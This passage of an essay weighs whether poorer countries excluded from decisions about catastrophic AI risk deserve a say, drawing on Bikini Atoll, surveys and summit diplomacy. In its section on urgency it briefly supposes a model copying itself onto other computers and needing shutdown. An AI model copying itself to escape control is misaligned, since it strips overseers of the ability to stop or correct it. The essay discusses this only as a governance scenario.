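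The example depends on people everywhere weighing gains and losses in the same way, and they may not. In Chad about one child in ten dies before the age of five, so a parent there might accept a larger risk for better medicine than a parent in Norway would. Giving poorer countries a vote would stop rich countries from ignoring poorer countries' losses, but it might not make decisions more cautious.

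### Exclusion with and without extraction

Excluding people from a decision about a risk they share can be wrong even if nobody has taken anything from them, so this argument does not depend on mines, data work or colonial history. Norway is rich, sells no coltan and was never an overseas colony, yet its people have the same claim as Nigerians not to die in a gamble they had no part in. People in both countries would still have that claim if AI companies paid generously for every mineral and every hour of data work.

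Ypi objects to unequal terms of association, so on her account this exclusion would be close to a colonial wrong in itself. But the same would then be true of Norway's exclusion, and few critics of AI colonialism want to say that.

Extraction can still strengthen the case of those who have suffered from it, as in the Marshall Islands. In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the people of Bikini Atoll to leave their home so that the United States could test atomic bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The 167 islanders agreed. The United States, which administered the Marshall Islands, exploded 67 nuclear weapons there by 1958. One, in 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout sickened people on other atolls.

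The islanders have a claim to compensation that a vote on future nuclear policy would not settle. A tribunal later awarded them and their neighbours more than $2 billion, but the fund the United States had set up held only $150 million. A former moderator in Nairobi with post-traumatic stress disorder has a similar claim, whether or not Kenya gets a seat on an AI council.

The islanders also have better grounds for distrust than Norwegians do, because when the same government promises to manage another dangerous technology for everyone's benefit, they know how it treated them the last time. Past extraction is imperfect evidence about the future, since governments and their officials change. But it is reasonable for the islanders to ask for stronger guarantees from a government that has already broken a promise.

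The Bikinians' agreement also means very little, because they were in no position to refuse the navy. A poor country's signature on an AI treaty could be hard to interpret for the same reason. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, countries that stay out would get no AI chips. Kenya can't make its own, so it might sign regardless of what it thought of the risk. Norway is rich but would be under the same pressure, so dependence alone is enough to make a signature hard to interpret. A history of extraction helps to explain why some countries are so dependent and have little else to bargain with.

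### Reasons to let a few decide

Defenders of concentrated decisions can appeal to urgency. If a model starts to copy itself onto other computers, nobody should wait for a vote in New York before shutting it down. Such an emergency justifies acting first and explaining later, as governments do in epidemics. The argument is much weaker when officials have months to think, as in the talks about cryptography, which lasted from the summer until December, long enough to consult a few more governments. Governments can also create the urgency themselves, since racing a rival makes every decision urgent.

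They can also appeal to competence. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only American federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for such dangers, and most countries have no comparable agency. But skill is more widely spread than power. In 2002, three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur found the first fast and fully reliable general test of whether a number is prime, a problem closely related to cryptography. India could have supplied people able to assess the new findings. Expertise is also more useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is than for deciding how much risk is worth taking.

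Another defence is that those who control a dangerous technology have a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

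If this argument is right, the United States and China can restrain their own companies without anyone's permission, and would breach their duty by waiting for a world agreement. But it does not entitle either government to impose more risk. A state that urged its companies to go faster would violate the duty that supposedly justified its special role.

This difference between reducing a risk and imposing one is probably the best answer to the critics. A homeowner needs her neighbours' consent to store explosives in her house, but not to put out a fire there. A great power that refuses to release a model able to design viruses resembles the homeowner putting out a fire. Its exclusive position may be objectionable, but whether the refusal is right doesn't depend on how many countries vote for it.

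The distinction is less clear when other people bear the burden of safety measures. Keeping attack methods secret protects everyone from criminals, but it leaves foreign governments unable to tell which of their old messages are at risk. Denying chips to a hospital network in Brazil may reduce a shared risk slightly while harming patients considerably. A government that wants to take such measures for safety owes the people they would harm a hearing, and sometimes compensation.

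Wider participation is also problematic because many governments don't represent their people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. If each state had a vote, a dictator could trade his citizens' safety for chips and surveillance equipment. Buchanan and Keohane avoid this by asking only democratic states for consent, but governments would disagree about which states qualify. V-Dem, for example, counts India as an autocracy, although hundreds of millions of people vote there.

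China is one of the two powers that decide now, so this objection can't support the present arrangement. It better supports adding other kinds of representation. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery, roughly in proportion to the world's population. A similar assembly couldn't inspect a secret attack, but it could discuss how much risk is acceptable.

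### What governments and publics want

Governments of the Global South have asked mainly for access to AI and a place in the discussion. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country, India put development and shared access at the centre of the agenda. More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the summit that a handful of countries and a few billionaires must not decide the future of AI. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, replied in effect that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

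The United Nations went a little further in August 2025, when its General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to all governments. The following February, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's members and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can assess catastrophic risk but can't order anyone to act on it. Druzin and colleagues note that even the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically deal with the risk of extinction.

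Some poorer countries have formally recognised the danger. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India and Indonesia joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their own plans focus less on this danger. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which groups risks under four headings: environmental, system-level, structural and to African values. In the paper's account, these include electronic waste, biased systems, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge, but not losing control of an AI system.

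Okolo and Raji see the lack of representation as part of a cycle in which countries without AI industries follow standards written elsewhere. They propose money and training as well as seats at meetings, because a delegate with no technical staff can do little there. Some governments are building this expertise on their own. Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* reports that India's central bank has a committee on stronger protection for financial data.

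People in much of Asia and Latin America are keener on AI than people in North America. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, 80 per cent of Indonesians and 77 per cent of Thais thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Most respondents in the Latin American countries also saw more benefits than drawbacks. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than average.

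The Pew Research Center, an American institute, found more mixed views in a 2025 survey of 25 countries. About half of people in Brazil and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, while Indians were much less worried. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI. People who know little about a technology can still have a right to decide about it, but their survey answers are weak evidence of what they would choose after hearing the arguments.

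These figures are hard to reconcile with critics' description of the Global South as a victim of AI. But people who are enthusiastic about AI may well want a say in its rules rather than leave them to Washington or Beijing. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. The median across the 25 countries was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own government.

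Critics need evidence of this kind before they claim to speak for billions of people. Most academic articles on digital colonialism have lead authors at institutions in richer countries, and a professor in London has no more authority to represent Indonesians than a company in San Francisco. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya can speak for the workers who joined it, and an elected government, despite its faults, can speak for its voters. A critic without members or voters can still be right that decision-makers have excluded people, but that does not establish what those people would decide. On present evidence, many would ask for more AI.
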